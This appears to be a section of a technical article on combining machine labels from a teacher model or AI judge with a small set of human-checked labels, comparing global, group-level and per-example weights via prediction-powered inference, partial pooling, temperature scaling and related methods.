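Ordinary self-training has the same three terms but divides the last two sums by the total number of inputs instead of the number of trusted ones. With 150 trusted inputs out of 30,000, this makes the correction 200 times weaker. If the task is to estimate an average and the machine labels are 0.1 too high, the estimate from ordinary self-training will be almost 0.1 too high, and adding more machine labels doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues point out that neither confidence cut-offs nor extra weight on the trusted labels fixes this problem.

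The loss is called doubly robust because it works whether the teacher is perfect or useless. A perfect teacher's labels count as fully as true ones, and with a useless teacher the estimate still approaches the truth as trusted labels accumulate. The method beat ordinary self-training on the ImageNet image dataset and on object detection in driving data.

However, the loss protects against bias but not higher variance. It is close to PPI with λ = 1, so in an evenly matched contest, a teacher no better than a coin toss would make 100 trusted labels worth only 50. Tuning λ prevents that. The loss also requires the trusted inputs to resemble the rest, and they won't if people check only the examples that are easy to check.

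The minus sign creates another risk for neural networks. If the teacher labelled a trusted photograph of a dog "cat", the second term subtracts the cross-entropy for "cat". A network that memorizes the photograph can then lower the total loss without limit by making "cat" ever less probable. Backward correction has the same weakness.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) explains why weighting can't replace the correction. It describes an analysis of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the best weight on synthetic data shrinks towards zero as the datasets grow. The mismatch between the two kinds of data also sets a minimum test error that even the best weights can't get below. PPI avoids this limit by estimating the bias of the synthetic labels and subtracting it.

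### A direct test of global and group weights

*Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) compared one λ with a separate λ for each context. The task is to aim a radio base station's beam at a device, given the device's position. The best direction is straight towards the device if nothing is in the way, but if the device is behind a building, the strongest signal may arrive by another path. The teacher doesn't account for buildings and always gives the straight-line direction, so its labels are right where the device is in the line of sight and often far off elsewhere.

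The training set had 30,000 positions in a simulated city, and between 150 and 3,000 of them had true labels. For each context c, the loss is

λ_c·(N_c/N)·(machine-label loss, unchecked) + (n_c/n)·[(true-label loss, trusted) − λ_c·(machine-label loss, trusted)]

where N_c and n_c are the numbers of unchecked and trusted positions in that context. The total adds the two contexts together. At every training step, the code sets each λ_c by comparing the gradients from true and machine labels on the trusted positions in that context. The more closely they agree, the higher λ_c is. The table gives the results with 150 trusted labels.

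| Method | In the line of sight | Behind buildings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | Worse than with machine labels | Among the best | Baseline |
| Ordinary self-training | Near optimal | Worse than trusted labels only | Worse than baseline |
| Doubly robust, λ untuned | Near optimal | Worse than trusted labels only | Worse than baseline |
| One tuned λ | About the same as trusted labels only | About the same as trusted labels only | About the same as baseline |
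| One tuned λ for each context | Matched the doubly robust method | Matched trusted labels only | Best |

The single λ fell to 0 during training, so that method discarded perfect labels at line-of-sight positions to avoid bad ones behind buildings. With a separate λ for each context, the model used the good labels and ignored the bad ones. A plausible reason the single λ fell all the way to 0 is that once the student has learned the line-of-sight positions, it has almost no gradient left there, so the positions behind buildings dominate the calculation.

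The last two methods differ only in the number of λs, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of the level. The results are medians of ten runs, and the advantage was largest when trusted labels were scarce. But the conditions were ideal for group weights, because Ruah and colleagues knew the two contexts in advance and the boundary between them was exactly where the teacher began to fail. Their loss for angles has an upper limit, so the experiment doesn't test the risk of an unlimited negative loss. They also didn't test a separate weight for each label.

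### Groups based on the judge's own scores

We may not know which examples an AI judge scores reliably. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) therefore group examples by the judge's own scores. They sort the examples by score, divide them into ten equal groups and give each group its own λ. This sets λ at the group level, using a per-example signal.

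In simulations with two groups, setting λ separately for each group made no difference when the judge was equally good in both. When the judge's bias or noise differed between the groups, separate settings narrowed the confidence interval substantially, while a single λ did little better than human ratings alone.

Fisch and colleagues then estimated how often a summarization system's output was faithful to the source document, using 2,727 summaries from the Seahorse dataset. At best, a single λ made the interval about 10% narrower than human ratings alone, and group settings made it about 20% narrower. They also report that 300 human ratings with group settings gave as narrow an interval as about 600 without the judge. Doubling the ratings would narrow the interval by 29%, so this result and the 20% figure probably come from different sample sizes. Moving from a single λ to group settings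 helped by a similar amount on other tasks, increasing the narrowing from 20% to 30% for question answering and from 25% to 35% for classifying galaxies.

Part of the gain comes from checking more examples in groups where the judge's confidence suggests more errors. On the galaxy data, this accounted for about 10 percentage points of the reduction in width. The method requires the developer to fix the groups before collecting human ratings, and its guarantees hold only for large samples. These experiments measure a system's quality and don't train a model, so they show how much information the machine labels contain, but not how well a student would learn from them.

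### Using confidence to choose what people check

Confidence can guide the checking even if it is too unreliable to use as a weight. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, proposed a method called confidence-driven inference:

1. A language model labels every text, then states the probability that each label is correct.
2. A small predictor learns from the human labels collected so far how the model's error depends on its stated confidence.
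3. People check each text with a probability π, which is higher where the predicted error is larger.
4. The estimate corrects for this uneven checking by multiplying each human correction by 1/π.

In an estimate of an average, each text contributes λf + (Y − λf)/π if somebody checks it and λf if nobody does. A text with π = 0.1 gets checked one time in ten, and its correction is multiplied by ten when it does. Each text's expected contribution is therefore Y, whatever the values of λ, π or the model's confidence. Bad confidence scores increase the variance of the estimate but don't add bias.

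The table shows results for labels from GPT-4o and 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 human labels, combined with GPT-4o's, were as useful as 650 human labels alone. The simpler method checks texts at random and sets λ to 1. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the right value.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, simpler method | Intervals containing the right value, GPT-4o only |
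|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

GPT-4o's labels matched people's labels most often on the global warming task, yet using those labels alone led to the wrong conclusion about how headlines use words such as "expert" and "proven". High overall agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the errors are harmless for a particular purpose.

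The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from confidence, because the simpler method also lacks a tuned λ. Tuning alone should have prevented the simpler method's losses on the two politeness tasks. But λ is not a complete safeguard, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly chosen checking probabilities can make the result worse than collecting the same number of human labels at random.

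*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses that weakness by learning one smooth curve per group that maps uncertainty to checking probability. Ma and Candès argue that optimizing each example's probability separately, though possible in theory, reacts too strongly to errors in the uncertainty scores. OPAL chooses each curve's few parameters to minimize the estimated variance of the final answer. It also tunes λ, once before people check the labels and again afterwards.

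In one test, Ma and Candès compared the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under and over 40, using 19,596 chest X-ray records. People checked 10% to 20% of the labels. OPAL made the checked labels nearly three times as useful as they would be alone. It also did better than checking labels in proportion to uncertainty, and its estimates varied less over 500 repetitions. Developers could set training weights similarly by learning a single curve that maps confidence to weight, much as Meta-Weight-Net learns a curve that maps loss to weight.

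### What a finer level costs

Each additional setting needs its own evidence. To estimate an accuracy p to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/0.05²

checked labels. For an accuracy of 80%, that is 246. Ten groups with similar accuracy need about 2,460, because labels checked in one group reveal nothing certain about another.

Choosing a level can take far fewer checked labels, because the developer only needs to know whether the groups differ enough to justify separate weights. The next table compares two equally large groups with an overall accuracy of 80%. The middle column gives the number of checked labels per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column applies the variance formula from the averaging example, with perfect reliability weights.

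| Accuracy in the two groups | Checked labels per group | Reduction in variance from separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 65% | 24 | 20% |
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 10% |
| 85% and 75% | 247 | 2.7% |
| 82.5% and 77.5% | 1,000 | 0.7% |

Differences in variance that take many checks to detect barely affect the result, so if 50 checks per group show no clear gap, the developer loses little by using one weight. But a small bias that favours one chatbot can still matter in a large dataset, as the averaging example showed.

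Small samples can also make equally accurate groups look different. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate in all ten groups and the developer checks 20 labels in each. The best and worst groups will typically appear 25 or 30 points apart by chance, for example 95% and 65%. Weights based on those figures would only add noise, and could fail the break-even rule for errors in the weights.

### Pulling group estimates towards the overall one

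Partial pooling is a standard statistical compromise between one estimate for everything and a separate estimate for each group. It keeps only part of each group's deviation from the overall accuracy. The share it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the overall accuracy, n is the number of checked labels in the group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. The second term in the denominator is the chance variation in the group's estimate. The more of the observed difference that chance could explain, the closer the estimate moves to the overall figure.

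In the running example, p is 0.8, and τ is 0.15 because the two halves lie 15 points above and below the average. The table uses these values for a group in which 60% of the checked labels are correct.

| Checked labels in the group | Share of the deviation kept | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 72% |
| 20 | 74% | 65% |
| 100 | 93% | 61% |

The developer can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the observed group accuracies. With 20 checks per group, chance contributes a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, τ is about 0.15. If their standard deviation is 9 points or less, τ is close to 0 and every group gets the overall estimate. The setting can therefore fall anywhere between the global level and the group level, depending on the estimated τ.

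With only two or three groups, the estimate of τ is unreliable. Partial pooling also assumes that the developer has no prior reason to expect a particular group to differ. If the judge's training data included none of one language, pulling its estimated accuracy in that language towards the average would probably make the estimate too high.

Partial pooling can't produce useful weights for individual labels. A group with one checked label keeps only 12% of its deviation from the overall average, and a label that somebody has checked no longer needs an estimated weight. Weighting unchecked labels individually requires a signal such as confidence, which can be recalibrated on the trusted set.

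### Recalibrating every confidence with one number

Temperature scaling is a simple way to recalibrate. For a two-way label, it converts the confidence p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divides them by a temperature T and converts the result back into a probability. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the trusted set. A T above 1 lowers the judge's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The table uses T = 2.

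| Original confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Original weight, 2p − 1 | Recalibrated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Temperature scaling changes every per-example weight with one global parameter. It also changes the ratios between weights. The label with an original confidence of 0.95 used to count three times as much as the one with 0.65, and now counts about four times as much. Because temperature scaling estimates only one number, it needs far fewer trusted labels than a separate correction for each group. Hofer and colleagues note that λ in PPI is also a kind of recalibration, since it multiplies all the judge's scores by the same factor.

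Temperature scaling never changes which answer the judge prefers or how the labels rank by confidence, so if confidence doesn't already separate right labels from wrong ones, changing the temperature won't fix that.

Dividing by T also can't remove a bias towards one kind of answer. In the earlier example of a judge that favoured longer responses, the log-odds for the longer response were always 1 too high. Subtracting 1 from those log-odds would correct all four cases. This needs only one more parameter, but the developer has to suspect the bias first.

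A stricter goal is multicalibration, which requires confidence to be accurate within many groups as well as overall. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) measures the largest remaining error over all groups and confidence bands. In the setting it analyses most fully, the uncertainty in that measurement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. With ten confidence bands, going from 10 groups to 100 increases the uncertainty by about 20%.

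This is consistent with needing ten times as many labels for ten groups, because the two figures measure different things. Futami and Ishida's measure multiplies each group's error by its share of the data, so an error of 5 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the data counts as half a point. A developer can therefore check with few labels that no group adds much to the overall error, but needs many labels to know the accuracy within a small group.

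### Testing the levels on the same labels

A developer can compare the levels directly by training the same student on the same machine labels with different weights:

1. Split the trusted set into one part for setting the weights and another for testing the students. If some trusted labels also go into training, use the same ones in every version.
2. Compute the weights for each version in the table below, and divide them by their average in each batch, so that the average weight is always 1.
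3. Give every version the same amount of tuning and the same number of training steps.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, using the same seeds for every version, so that each comparison starts from the same initial model and sees the data in the same order.

| Version | Weights | What a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 1 for every label | The baseline for all the others |
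| Group | Reliability of each group, after partial pooling | Against global: the value of knowing the group |
| Per-example | 2p − 1, after recalibration | Against group: the value of finer confidence |
| Shuffled within groups | The per-example weights, reassigned at random inside each group | Against per-example: whether confidence adds anything within groups |
| Shuffled across the dataset | The per-example weights, reassigned at random | Against global: the effect of uneven weights alone |

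Keeping the average weight constant matters because a version with lower weights would otherwise rely less on the machine labels relative to any trusted labels or regularizer. Its advantage could then come from a better global weight.

The shuffled versions are necessary because random variation in the weights can by itself affect a neural network. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, resampling beat weighting even though each label had the same average influence. But shuffled weights can't replace the global version. In the running example, the best weights make the 1,000 labels worth 450 perfect ones, equal weights make them worth 360, and the best weights in shuffled order make them worth 288. A developer who compared the best weights only with the shuffled ones would see a gain of 56%, but the gain over equal weights is 25%.

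Detecting a smaller gap between two versions takes more seeds. If the difference between the versions typically varies by 1 percentage point from seed to seed, detecting an average gap of 1 point takes about 10 runs of each version, and detecting half a point takes about 34.

More seeds don't make up for a small test set. Suppose exactly one of two students is right on 10% of the test questions. The measured accuracy gap between them is then uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points in either direction with 500 questions, and by about 1.4 with 2,000. The developer should also compare accuracy within each group, since a student can improve on easy inputs and get worse on hard ones while its overall score stays the same.
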